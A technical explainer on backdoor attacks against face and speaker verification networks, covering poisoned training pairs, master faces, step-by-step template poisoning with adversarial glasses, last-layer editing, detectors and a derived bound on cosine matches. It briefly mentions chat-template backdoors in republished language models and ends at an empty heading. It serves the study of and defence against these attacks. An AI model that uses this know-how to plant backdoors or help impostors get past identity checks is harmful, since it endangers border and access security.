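# Backdoor attacks on metric-learning and Siamese verification models

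## How does a similarity-based system verify a person, and what is a backdoor in it?

Biometric verification automatically checks that a person is who they claim to be, using their face, voice or another bodily trait. In most current systems, a neural network turns each photo or recording into a list of numbers, and the system accepts the claim if two lists are similar enough. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the network and that appears only on inputs they have chosen. A border gate with a backdoored network could let one particular impostor through while handling everybody else correctly, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

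### From two photos to a decision

The running example is a passport gate, which *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) also uses. A camera photographs a traveller, and the system compares the picture with the one in the passport. The passport photo is the enrolled template, the reference picture that an authority recorded earlier, at enrolment. A company that uses face recognition to control its doors would instead keep a gallery, a collection of templates for all its employees.

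The new picture from the camera is the probe. Software crops the face out of both pictures and scales the crops to a fixed size. In the version of FaceNet (a widely used face recognition network) that Zehavi and colleagues tested, each crop has 160 × 160 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 76,800 numbers in total. The network reduces these to 512 numbers, called the embedding of the face. The system uses the position of the whole embedding relative to the embeddings of other pictures, so the individual numbers need not mean anything to a human reader.

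A network that passes two inputs through the same weights and compares the results is a Siamese network. The comparison is often the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose each embedding had two numbers instead of 512, with (3, 4) for the passport photo and (8, 6) for the live photo. The dot product is 24 + 24 = 48, the lengths are 5 and 10, and the cosine is 48/50 = 0.96. A stranger's photo with the embedding (4, −3) would score (12 − 12)/25 = 0 against the same passport photo. The live vector is twice as long as the passport vector, but this doesn't affect the score because cosine depends only on direction.

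Many systems scale every embedding to length 1 and then measure squared Euclidean distance. For such vectors the two measures carry the same information:

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2-2\,u\cdot v=2\,(1-\cos(u,v))$$

After scaling, the passport vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the live photo vector is (0.8, 0.6). Their squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals 2(1 − 0.96). The stranger's vector is (0.8, −0.6), and its squared distance from the passport vector is 2.00.

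Finally, the system applies a threshold to decide whether two photos show the same person. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) shows a handful of photo pairs with difficult poses and lighting that a threshold of 1.1 classifies without error. This threshold is a squared distance on a scale from 0 to 4, equivalent to a cosine of 0.45 by the identity above. Over a large population, no threshold is perfect. A stricter threshold admits fewer impostors (false acceptances) but turns away more genuine travellers (false rejections), so the operator has to choose a balance.

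Voice systems work in much the same way. *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a set-up in which a speaker enrols with $n$ utterances and the system stores the average of their embeddings. A later utterance passes if its similarity to that average exceeds the threshold.

### How training places the embeddings

Metric learning is the name for training a network so that distances between embeddings reflect whether inputs belong together. FaceNet does it with triplets: an anchor photo $a$, a positive $p$ of the same person, and a negative $n$ of somebody else. With $f$ for the network and $\alpha$ for a margin, the triplet loss is

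$$L=\sum_i\Big[\lVert f(a_i)-f(p_i)\rVert^2-\lVert f(a_i)-f(n_i)\rVert^2+\alpha\Big]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values by zero. The loss vanishes once every negative is farther from its anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2.

In the toy example, the passport, the live photo and the stranger give 0.08 − 2.00 + 0.2, which is below zero, so this triplet contributes nothing to training. Replacing the stranger with a lookalike at (0.28, 0.96), only 0.128 from the passport, gives 0.08 − 0.128 + 0.2 = 0.152, so training will push the lookalike away. Most random triplets resemble the one with the stranger, so choosing hard ones matters a good deal. However, early in training the very hardest negatives can make the network collapse and give every face the same embedding.

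The contrastive loss is a simpler, related loss that pulls the two items in a matching pair together and pushes those in a non-matching pair apart until they clear a margin. *VoxCeleb* (Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman, 2017) measured the benefit of this kind of training for voices. Comparing features from a network trained to name speakers by cosine similarity gave an equal error rate (defined below; lower is better) of 10.2%. A Siamese network trained with the contrastive loss reduced it to 7.8%. *VoxCeleb2* (Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman, 2018) reached 3.95% on the same test with a deeper network and far more data. Zhai and colleagues train with another related loss, GE2E.

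If training succeeds, the model maps all pictures of one person to a narrow cone of directions. Zehavi and colleagues observe that a space with several hundred dimensions can hold a huge number of these cones, nearly all almost perpendicular to one another. An attacker has to either use this geometry or disrupt it.

### Fixed formulas and learned heads

The fixed-distance comparison described so far uses a set formula and a threshold, and training adjusts nothing in the comparison itself. Some systems use a learned comparison head instead. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes a network that subtracts the two embeddings number by number and takes absolute values, $\Delta_i=|\phi_i(X)-\phi_i(Y)|$, where $\phi(X)$ is the embedding of photo $X$. The resulting 1,792 differences go through two further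 trained layers, which output a probability that the photos show the same person. A probability above 0.5 counts as a match. Swapping the photos leaves every $\Delta_i$ unchanged, so the order of the inputs cannot affect the result.

Where an attacker can place a backdoor depends on how the system compares embeddings. A fixed measure such as cosine similarity has no weights to corrupt, so the backdoor must go into the network that produces the embeddings. A learned comparison head has millions of weights, so it can hold the backdoor itself. Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor entirely in the head and left the embedding layers unchanged.

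### Verification, identification and people the network has never seen

Verification means deciding whether two inputs come from the same person, while identification means deciding which person an input comes from. In closed-set identification, the list of possible people is fixed in advance, so the task is ordinary classification. For example, the speaker identification network of Nagrani and colleagues has 1,251 outputs, one for each speaker in its training data.

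A border gate must verify people who did not appear in its training data, since nobody could train it on every future passport holder. This is called open-set verification. A Siamese network allows it because the network learns a general notion of "same face", and the operator can add people to the gallery without retraining. To test open-set performance, researchers must keep training and test identities separate. Guo and colleagues removed 564 people from their training set because they also appeared in the test sets.

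### The BadNets recipe

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the form of backdoor attack on neural networks that most later work starts from, and applied it to classifiers. The attacker copies a random share of the training images, draws a small patch on each copy, labels the copies with a class of the attacker's choice, adds them to the training set, and trains as usual. The network learns its normal task and also learns to assign that class to images with the patch. The patch is called the trigger, a term that in later work also covers objects, utterances and a particular person's face.

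Gu and colleagues trained handwritten-digit classifiers to give a false label when a single bright pixel appeared in the corner of the image. They tried all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of images with the pixel. With US traffic signs they used a yellow square about the size of a sticky note. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%. They also stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photo of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

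### Why the recipe does not carry over

BadNets ties a patch to an output class. Suppose an attacker wants to pass as Anna, who will apply for her first passport next year. The gate's network has no output class for Anna, and its training data contain no picture of her to copy or relabel. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) therefore separates two roles that are the same in a classifier. The target is the training speaker whose label the attacker uses to poison the data, and the victim is the enrolled speaker whom the attacker wants to impersonate later.

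Zhai and colleagues argue that trying to get round this problem by putting the same trigger on recordings of every training speaker, so that it matches anybody, must either fail or make the model much less accurate. Training pushes different speakers apart, and the trigger would have to lie near all of them. They tested the method with two network designs on two datasets. In three of the four combinations, the model accepted the trigger for at most 2.5% of enrolments. In the fourth, it accepted the trigger for 99.5%, but the equal error rate on ordinary speech had risen from 12.0% to 21.1%, which anyone testing the model would notice.

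Under a fixed-distance comparison, geometry limits how many different people one probe can match. Take an idealised system in which different people's embeddings are exactly perpendicular and a match needs a cosine of at least 0.45. The squares of the probe's cosines with these embeddings add up to at most 1. Each match contributes at least 0.45² = 0.2025, so a single probe can match at most four people. Real embeddings are only roughly perpendicular, which makes the limit approximate, but it is still hard to make one probe match thousands of people without moving those people's embeddings closer together. A learned head does not have this limit, because its layers can output "match" for large differences as well as small ones. The master face, a face that a backdoored model matches with every enrolled person, was first built in a system with a learned head.

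This argument does not rule out attacks on a single victim or a chosen pair of people, but it means the attacker needs something other than a patch and a class label.

### How researchers score an attack

A backdoor has to work when the attacker wants it to and stay out of sight otherwise, and the usual measures follow from that.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked comparisons that give the result the attacker wants. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, define it for classifiers as the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Verification studies use different units, so their rates are not directly comparable. Zehavi and colleagues count pairs of photos. Guo and colleagues count enrolled people whom the attacker can impersonate, with one attempt or with three. Zhai and colleagues try a series of triggers against each enrolled speaker and count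 a success if any of them passes. A clean model's rate is a useful baseline, since ordinary false acceptances also count as successes. In the tests of Guo and colleagues on still photos, an unmodified network accepted the attackers' faces in 0.55% to 1.78% of single attempts.

Benign accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on comparisons the attacker does not target. Researchers compare it with the same model's accuracy before the attack. Speaker verification papers more often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate. Zhai and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different figure, the average of the two rates.

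The poisoning rate is the share of training examples or pairs that the attacker has altered. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines it as $|D_p|/(|D_p|+|D_b|)$, where $D_p$ is the set of poisoned examples and $D_b$ is the set of clean ones. Even a low rate can mean many altered pairs. The master-face experiments trained on more than 20 million pairs, so a rate of 1% meant altering over 200,000. The measure does not apply to attacks that edit the weights of a finished model.

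The same few datasets recur throughout this literature:

- LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) has about 13,200 photos of 5,749 people, with a standard test of 6,000 pairs.
- SLLFW is a harder version of LFW whose non-matching pairs show people with similar faces.
- YTF (YouTube Faces) has 3,425 videos of 1,595 people, all of whom also appear in LFW.
- VGGFace2, which Cao, Shen and colleagues (2017) collected from Google Image Search, has 3.31 million photos of 9,131 people in varied poses and at different ages.
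- TIMIT has clean studio-quality recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each.
- VoxCeleb has noisy speech from celebrity videos on YouTube, with 1,251 speakers in the first release and 6,112 in the second.

The choice of test set can change how safe a model looks. Before the attack, the FaceNet model that Zehavi and colleagues used scored 99.35% on LFW and 94.85% on SLLFW, where telling people apart requires a stricter threshold. With a stricter threshold, it is also harder for a backdoor to make the model accept one person as another.

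## Who could plant a backdoor, and at what stage?

Several parties help build and run a face recognition system for a passport gate. One collects photos, another trains a network on them, a company may download and adapt the trained network, and an operator enrols people. A dishonest participant could plant a backdoor at any of these stages, but what they must know and hide differs considerably between stages.

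Xinyun Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added black-framed glasses to faces in a few training photos so that anyone wearing such glasses passes as a chosen person. A company that trains a network for a client could build in the master face of Guo and colleagues. Zehavi and colleagues edit the last layer of a finished network, which an attacker could then republish as a fine-tuned version, meaning one trained a little further for a particular task. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, corrupt one enrolled person's stored template without changing the network.

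| Point of entry | What the attacker must know | What they can change | Control of probe and gallery | What must stay unnoticed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying training data | Possibly nothing about the network | Some training examples, sometimes their labels | Probe: must show the trigger. Gallery: none | The altered examples, and any loss of accuracy | Black-framed glasses (2017) |
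| Training the model for a client | Everything about the training, but not who will enrol | Data, labels, loss function and settings | Probe: must show the chosen face. Gallery: none | Any misbehaviour on ordinary faces | Master face, Guo and colleagues |
| Republishing an altered model | Architecture and weights, plus photos of the targeted people | Weights of the last layer | None over either | The edit, and any loss of accuracy | Last-layer editing, Zehavi and colleagues |
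| Corrupting templates after deployment | The network, the updating rule and one photo of the victim | One person's template, through accepted logins only | Probe: full physical control. Gallery: indirect | Rejected attempts, and any trouble for the victim | Template poisoning, Lovisotto and colleagues |

### Control over training

In their overview, Guo and colleagues sort backdoor attacks by how much of the training the attacker controls. Under full control, the attacker trains the network and can choose the data, labels, loss function and every other setting. Under partial control, someone else trains the network and the attacker can only get altered examples into the training data, for instance by posting them online for others to collect. If the attacker can also falsify the labels, it is a corrupted-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the honest trainer assigns the labels, so the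 attacker alters images that really belong to the target class.

The overview sorts defences by what the defender inspects. Data-level defences look for a trigger in each input during use, model-level defences examine the network, and training-dataset-level defences search for poisoned examples. A client who buys a finished network never sees its training data, so they can check only the inputs and the network. Some clients cannot see the weights either and have to judge the network by its outputs.

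An honest trainer can check the training data and easily spot mislabelled photos. An attacker with partial control therefore has to keep the number of false labels very small, or leave the labels alone and make the trigger hard to see. An attacker who does the training can mislabel as many photos as they like.

A trigger shown to a real camera has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. The backdoor also has to survive if the client fine-tunes the network or prunes it to save computing power.

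This scheme dates from 2021. Guo (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Deep Neural Networks*, keeps it and applies it to face verification. The scheme covers only half of the table above. Guo and colleagues set aside attacks that edit weights directly, which they considered inflexible and of limited interest. That judgement looks premature now that Zehavi and colleagues have merged and split identities by editing weights. The scheme also excludes template poisoning, because the attacker has no influence on training.

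### Bad data, dishonest trainers and republished models

According to the overview by Guo and colleagues, the glasses attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with about one in 10,000 training photos poisoned. Accuracy on clean photos was 97.5%, close to that of an unpoisoned network. The test used a classifier with a fixed list of people, so it doesn't show that the attack would work against somebody who enrols later.

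Researchers disagree about whether attackers can reach the training data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, consider this unrealistic in many cases because access is often restricted. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) argues that poisoning is practical for data gathered from the web. A supplier that trains on public collections like VGGFace2, which came from an image search, is probably more exposed than one that uses its own private photos.

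A supplier hired to train a model has full control over training, and the knowledge an attack requires, as part of the job. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022) points out that many businesses lack the computing power to train a face recognition network, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Backdoor Attacks and Their Defenses in Face Recognition* (2024) describes outsourcing of both training and hosting as common practice. An attack at this stage mainly requires the supplier, or an employee with enough access, to be dishonest.

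An attacker who republishes an altered model needs less, because anyone who downloads a public network has its architecture and weights. The attack of Zehavi and colleagues also requires some photos of the people it targets, but no photos of anyone else and no knowledge of the threshold the operator will later set. Since fine-tuning often changes only the last layers, an altered last layer would not look odd in a model presented as fine-tuned.

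The attacker has to persuade somebody to use their copy. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) assumes the same route for language models, in which an attacker downloads an open model file, replaces the script that formats conversations, and uploads the altered file to a public repository. Any application built on that file inherits the backdoor. A border agency is less likely than a small firm to download a free model, but its supplier may have started from one.

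A backdoor that works on an isolated network may fail in a complete face-recognition gate, which must also find and crop the face. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) note that earlier research found weaknesses in isolated components but left real-world pipelines underexplored.

### How a template can drift toward an impostor

Some systems update their stored templates because faces change with age and facial hair, and lighting varies. Lovisotto and colleagues give the example of Apple's Face ID, which can add a new picture to the template after a successful unlock, or after a failed one if the user promptly enters the right passcode. An attacker can't edit the template directly because it is stored in protected hardware, but they can add to it if the system accepts their pictures.

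The attacker in *Biometric Backdoors* can stand in front of the victim's device but cannot feed it digital images. They have one photo of the victim and know the network and the updating rule. They do not know the stored template, or exactly how close a picture must come to pass. Their aim is to be able to log in with their bare face, and they work toward it in steps:

1. The attacker designs a pair of coloured glasses that moves their own embedding toward the victim's. With $f$ for the network, $x$ for the attacker's photo, $y$ for the victim's and $\delta$ for the pattern on the glasses, they reduce $\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(y)\rVert$ in small steps and keep the intermediate versions. Additional terms favour smooth patterns in printable colours.
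2. They pick a version just strong enough for the system to accept. To estimate which one that is, they rehearse the attack on photos of other people and record how much disguise was necessary.
3. They present themselves in these glasses. If the system accepts the picture, it adds it to the victim's template. If not, they try a stronger disguise.
4. The enlarged template accepts faces a little closer to the attacker's own, so a milder disguise will now do. They repeat the process until the bare face passes.

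The number of submissions an attacker needs depends mainly on how the system uses the template. Suppose that faces lie on a line, ten stored pictures sit at 0, the system accepts anything within a distance of 1, and the attacker's undisguised face is at 1.5. If the system compares a probe with the nearest stored picture, one submission is enough. A disguised picture at 0.9 is accepted and stored, and the undisguised face is only 0.6 away from it. If the system compares the probe with the average of the stored pictures, the same submission moves that average by only 0.9/11, or about 0.08. The attacker then needs eight submissions, each placed 0.9 beyond the current average.

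Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 attacker–victim pairs from VGGFace2, using three networks and ten enrolled pictures per victim. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's undisguised photos. With nearest-picture comparison, 38–61% of attacks succeeded after one submission and 93–98% after three. With averaging, 1–4% succeeded after one submission, 9–20% after three and 77–97% after ten. Giving recent pictures more weight in the average, which helps a system keep up with a changing face, raised the success rate after three submissions to 55–86%. The submission counts include rejected submissions.

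The victim would hardly notice the attack, because false rejections of the victim and false acceptances of strangers barely changed, apart from a small rise in false acceptances with one type of classifier. In an earlier attack on a system that discarded old pictures, false rejections rose above 40% after five submissions and above 90% after ten. A victim rejected that often would soon enrol again, which would undo the attack.

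The attack is much weaker when the attacker doesn't know the network. When Lovisotto and colleagues designed the glasses on a substitute network, the success rate after ten submissions fell to between 5% and 30%. Even these rates overstate what such an attacker could achieve, because the researchers still fitted their estimate of the necessary disguise to the target system. They also drew the glasses onto existing photos instead of testing printed pairs in front of a camera. No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with newer networks or with real glasses.

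Calling this a backdoor stretches the usual definition, because the attack changes only one person's stored template and the network computes the same embeddings as before. Comparing the network's weights with those of a clean copy would therefore not reveal the attack. The attacker gains access only to that person's account, and loses it if the victim deletes the template and enrols again.

### Detecting the drift

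The poisoning pictures all pull the template toward the attacker, and the detector of Lovisotto and colleagues looks for this constant direction. For each new embedding $x_i$ it computes the difference $\Delta_i=c-x_i$ from the template's centre $c$, and then compares consecutive differences:

$$\cos\theta_{i+1}=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_{i+1}}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{i+1}\rVert}$$

A high value means that two updates in a row pulled the same way, and the system discards them.

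Genuine changes in appearance can also shift embeddings in a consistent direction, so the researchers tested the detector on more than 1.1 million legitimate updates, grouped by age, pose, facial hair and glasses. The equal error rate was 5.4% to 7.9% overall, depending on the network, but 11.3% to 14.6% for people wearing glasses, because sunglasses in particular shift embeddings very consistently. With the threshold set at the overall equal error rate, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second submission, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's undisguised photos.

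These last figures come from a system that averages its stored pictures. Under nearest-picture comparison, roughly half of the attackers could log in after one submission, before the detector had two updates to compare. The tests also submitted the poisoning pictures one after another. On a real phone the owner would log in between the attacker's visits, so a detector that compares only consecutive updates might miss the pattern.

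### Unattended doors and passport gates

An insider who is entitled to enrol can skip the gradual drift. In the attack of Chen and colleagues, the insider enrols while wearing a printed patch over features that face networks rely on heavily, such as those around the eyes and nose. Anyone who later wears the same patch gets an embedding close to the stored one. The success rate was 100% when the attackers designed the patch on the target network. On five other networks it ranged from 52% to almost 100%, depending largely on which photos they used for the design. Without the patch, at most 1.5% of faces matched. These are the researchers' own results, and nobody seems to have tested them independently yet.

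This attack requires enrolment without close supervision. Chen and colleagues surveyed 80 volunteers, a small sample, and found that many users enrol by uploading a photo and that supervision is rare at enrolment and later logins. They give the example of a university where students can update their own pictures. In a system like that, a patch or an odd pair of glasses might go unnoticed.

A passport gate is a much harder target. Zehavi and colleagues point out that border officers may tell travellers to take off their glasses or other accessories. This would defeat the 2017 glasses attack and triggers such as the green sunglasses and red hat considered in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025). Subtle makeup, which *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes as another possible trigger, is harder to forbid. Removing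 accessories offers no protection against a master face or an edited last layer, because neither attack needs one.

The templates are also hard to tamper with. Zehavi and colleagues note that a passport photo is part of a state-issued document that is difficult to forge, and that watch lists contain carefully selected pictures from government databases. A passport photo also stays the same until the holder gets a new passport, so repeated visits to the gate cannot gradually alter it.

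Someone who wants to share a passport could still act before the state issues it, if applicants supply their own photos. In face morphing, the applicant submits a blend of their face and an accomplice's, and the gate may then accept both people. This requires no backdoor, but it doesn't scale well to larger groups. Chen and colleagues report that the success of a related attack, which disguises the enrolled face to suit a known group of attackers, fell almost to zero when the group grew to ten.

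## Can one face be made to match everyone?

Face morphing works only for small groups of accomplices, but a supplier who trains the gate's network can make one face match almost anyone, including people who enrol after training. Guo and colleagues called this the Master Key attack. The attacker shows their own bare face and need not decide in advance whom to impersonate. The Master Key method depends on a learned comparison head, but an attacker who controls the training may also be able to get round the geometric limit on matches under cosine similarity.

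### Three conditions

In the system that Guo and colleagues attacked, a user types a PIN, the software fetches the photo $E$ enrolled under that PIN, and a camera takes a new photo $Q$. At a passport gate, the passport does the work of the PIN. The verifier $F$ outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the backdoored version must meet three conditions:

1. $F(Q,E)=1$ if both photos show the same person.
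2. $F(Q,E)=0$ if they show two different people, neither of whom is the attacker.
3. $F(Q,E)=1$ if $Q$ shows the attacker, whoever $E$ shows.

The first two conditions describe ordinary verification. Under the third, an attacker can walk through the gate with any stolen passport.

The camera takes a new photo at every attempt, so the third condition has to hold for photos of the attacker that the network was not trained on. An attacker who could feed a digital file straight into the verifier would have an easier task, because the network would only have to memorise a few particular images.

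### How the poisoned pairs work

The training data consist of pairs of photos. Half show the same person twice (label 1), and half show two different people (label 0). The attacker randomly picks enough pairs to reach the desired poisoning rate, then replaces the first photo in each with one of themselves and sets the label to 1. For example, a pair showing Ben and Carla with label 0 becomes a pair showing the attacker and Carla with label 1. The attacker thus appears with thousands of different people, always labeled as a match.

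Guo's thesis, which describes the experiment in more detail, gives the number of training pairs as 9.37 million, less than half the figure in the 2021 paper. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about 94,000 pairs were altered. The attacker made these pairs from only ten photos of themselves, so each photo appeared more than 9,000 times.

The verifier learns from these pairs through the usual cross-entropy loss. With $p_j$ for the match probability that it gives to pair $j$, $y_j$ for the label, and $D_b$ and $D_p$ for the clean and poisoned pairs, the loss is

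$$L=-\sum_{j\in D_b}\big[y_j\log p_j+(1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\big]-\sum_{j\in D_p}\log p_j$$

The second sum has only one term per pair because every poisoned pair has the label 1. If the verifier gives the attacker and Carla a match probability of 0.1, that pair adds 2.30 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Training therefore raises the probability for every pair that contains the attacker. If the poisoning rate is too low, these pairs have too little influence on the weights, but a rate that is too high may make ordinary verification worse. The researchers gave every training batch the same share of poisoned pairs.

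The comparison head receives the 1,792 absolute differences between the two embeddings. Its first layer has 4,096 units and replaces negative results with zero, and its second layer produces the single number that becomes the match probability. The head has about 7.3 million weights.

Guo and colleagues started from a pre-trained face recognition network and trained only the head, for a single pass through the data. The backdoor in this experiment is therefore in the head, not in the feature extractor as Chen and colleagues later wrote. A buyer who discarded the head and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity would remove this backdoor.

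### How often the master face passes

The training set contained 2.9 million VGGFace2 photos of 8,077 people, excluding anyone who also appears in the test sets. The three researchers took turns as the attacker, each with ten photos for training and three for testing. They took the test photos with different cameras, in different light and poses and against different backgrounds. They saved all images in the same JPEG format so that the network couldn't recognise the attacker's photos by their compression traces.

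To measure the attack success rate, they compared each test photo of the attacker with every photo in LFW and with the middle frame of every YTF video, though they reported the YTF test for only one of the three attackers. They measured accuracy on the standard LFW pairs and on 5,000 YTF pairs. The table uses the figures in Guo's thesis. With three attempts, an attack counts as successful if at least one of the three test photos passes.

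| Poisoning rate | LFW accuracy | LFW success, one attempt | LFW success, three attempts | YTF accuracy | YTF success, one attempt | YTF success, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 94.5% | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% | 85.9% | 2.6–3.2% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 93.5–94.3% | 56–79% | 84–86% | 85.9% | 68–83% | 90.3% |
| 2% | 93.1–94.3% | 82–97% | 95–99% | 85.7% | 90–98% | 99.2% |
| 3% | 93.2–94.4% | 85–98% | 99% | 85.7% | 92–99% | 99.5% |

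The backdoor lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, which a buyer would hardly notice without a clean version for comparison. Training took no longer than usual.

The experiment's detailed results do not support the summary in Guo and colleagues' overview of backdoor attacks, which gives a success rate above 90% and an accuracy of 94% at a poisoning rate of 1%. At that poisoning rate, the success rate exceeded 90% only on YTF with three attempts, and accuracy on YTF was 86%. On LFW, where accuracy was about 94%, three attempts succeeded against 84% to 86% of the enrolled photos. Most single-attempt success rates on LFW were above 90% at a poisoning rate of 2%, and nearly all were at 3%.

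One photo, which shows the attacker from the side, has the lowest single-attempt figures at every rate except 2%. Most of that attacker's training photos were frontal, and Guo suggests that a more varied set would help. This weakness would hardly matter at a passport gate, where people have to look into the camera.

Extra attempts help less than one might expect. At a poisoning rate of 1%, this attacker's three test photos matched 79%, 56% and 73% of enrolled LFW photos. If their failures were independent, at least one of the three would match in 97.5% of cases (1 − 0.207 × 0.439 × 0.275), but the measured rate was 86%. Some enrolled photos evidently don't match the master face whichever picture the attacker presents, so an attacker rejected at the gate might do better to use a different passport than to retry with the same one.

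The verifier in these experiments was also much less accurate than one at a border should be. For a later experiment, Guo trained a clean verifier of the same design, and it wrongly matched 9% of the LFW pairs that show two different people. Poor-quality photos and side views caused many of these errors, but the rate was still around 5% with good, nearly frontal photos. Frontex, the European border agency, recommends a false match rate of at most 0.1%. To get near that rate, an operator would have to require a match probability well above 0.5, and the published results do not show how often the master face would pass at such a threshold. Nobody outside the original group seems to have repeated the experiment with a learned head.

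### Why a learned head can hold the backdoor

A learned head can learn to treat an unusual difference in certain features as a match if that difference occurs only in pairs that contain the attacker. This is only a possible explanation of how the attack works, because Guo and colleagues did not examine which features their head used.

A toy verifier with two features shows that the idea is possible. Suppose both features lie between 0 and 1 for ordinary people, so no difference between two ordinary people can exceed 1. The attacker's second feature happens to be 3. The head computes

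$$z=1-4(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)+20\,\max(0,\Delta_2-1)$$

and reports a match if $z$ is positive. Two photos of Anna with differences of 0.1 and 0.1 give $z=0.2$, a match. Photos of Anna and Ben with differences of 0.5 and 0.4 give $z=-2.6$, no match. The last term is zero in both cases, as it is for any pair of ordinary people. The attacker's photo differs from Ben's by, say, 0.5 and 2.4. The first part of the formula gives −10.6, the last term adds 28, and the result is a clear match at 17.4.

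The real head can compute functions of this kind because its first layer contains 4,096 units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, then increase with it. The attacker's face only has to produce some combination of the 1,792 differences that ordinary pairs rarely show, so the head probably doesn't depend on a single odd feature. An enrolled person who resembles the attacker in the relevant features would weaken the signal, which may be why all three attempts failed on some photos.

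### Surviving later changes to the network

Guo tested whether a master face used to prove ownership of a model still works after fine-tuning and pruning. A company trains its own verifier to match a secret face with everyone. If it later suspects that a competitor has copied the model, it pairs the secret face with a few ordinary faces and checks how many of the pairs the competitor's model matches.

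To make one face match everyone, Guo trained the embedding network and the head together for ten passes through the data, with the secret face in 5% of the pairs. Accuracy on LFW was 94.2%, compared with 93.8% for a clean verifier. Further training on 830,160 pairs from 461 new people did not remove the backdoor. In each of 100 trials, the secret face still matched at least two of three ordinary faces. Pruning enough units to damage ordinary verification did not remove the backdoor either.

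These tests measured whether the mark was still detectable, which is easier to achieve than letting an attacker through on nearly every attempt. Guo also found that a mark in the head alone was less robust, but gave no figures. So it is unclear how much additional training the 2021 version would survive. A supplier who wanted a durable backdoor could train the whole network, as Guo did for the ownership mark.

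### The limit under cosine similarity

If different people's embeddings are exactly perpendicular, one probe can match at most four people at a cosine threshold of 0.45. The more general limit below also covers people whose embeddings are somewhat similar. That limit is an original calculation, not a published result.

Let $m$ be the attacker's embedding and $u_1,\dots,u_n$ the embeddings of the $n$ enrolled people it matches, all of length 1. Each match requires a cosine of at least the threshold $\tau$, so $m\cdot u_i\ge\tau$. Let $\rho$ be the largest cosine between any two of the enrolled people. The derivation compares two facts about the sum $S=u_1+\dots+u_n$:

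- The cosines with $m$ add up to at least $n\tau$, so $m\cdot S\ge n\tau$. Since $m$ has length 1, $S$ must be at least $n\tau$ long.
- The squared length of $S$ consists of $n$ terms $u_i\cdot u_i=1$ and $n(n-1)$ terms $u_i\cdot u_j\le\rho$. It is therefore at most $n+n(n-1)\rho$.

Together they give $n^2\tau^2\le n+n(n-1)\rho$. Dividing by $n$ and collecting terms gives, if $\tau^2>\rho$,

$$n\le\frac{1-\rho}{\tau^2-\rho}$$

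Realistic thresholds come from *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022), a study of six face recognition networks dating from 2019 to 2021. The thresholds are distances of 1.25, 1.18 and 1.12 for false match rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, equivalent to cosines of about 0.22, 0.30 and 0.37. The last three columns show the maximum number of people one embedding can match.

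| False match rate | Cosine threshold $\tau$ | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.05$ | $\rho=0.08$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22 | 20 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.1% | 0.30 | 11 | 23 | 92 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 7 | 10 | 16 |

At a threshold of 0.30, which corresponds to the false match rate that Frontex recommends, one embedding can match at most 11 people if their embeddings are perpendicular to one another, and at most 23 if their mutual cosine $\rho$ is 0.05. The limit then rises steeply, and there is no limit once $\rho$ reaches 0.09.

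The derivation uses only the sum of the mutual cosines, so it also holds if $\rho$ is their average among the matched people. To match a very large group at a threshold of 0.30, the attacker therefore needs people whose embeddings have an average cosine of about 0.09 or more with one another. Any large gallery will contain some pairs of strangers above 0.09, because cosines between random directions in 512 dimensions typically differ from zero by about 0.04 and thousands of people form millions of pairs. A few such pairs do little to raise a large group's average.

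A related calculation limits the share of the gallery that one probe can match. If embeddings point equally often in every direction of a 512-dimensional space, the squared cosine between any probe and a randomly chosen person averages 1/512. A match requires a squared cosine of at least 0.09, so whichever probe the attacker chooses, it can match at most one person in 46, or about 2%.

### Ways round the bound

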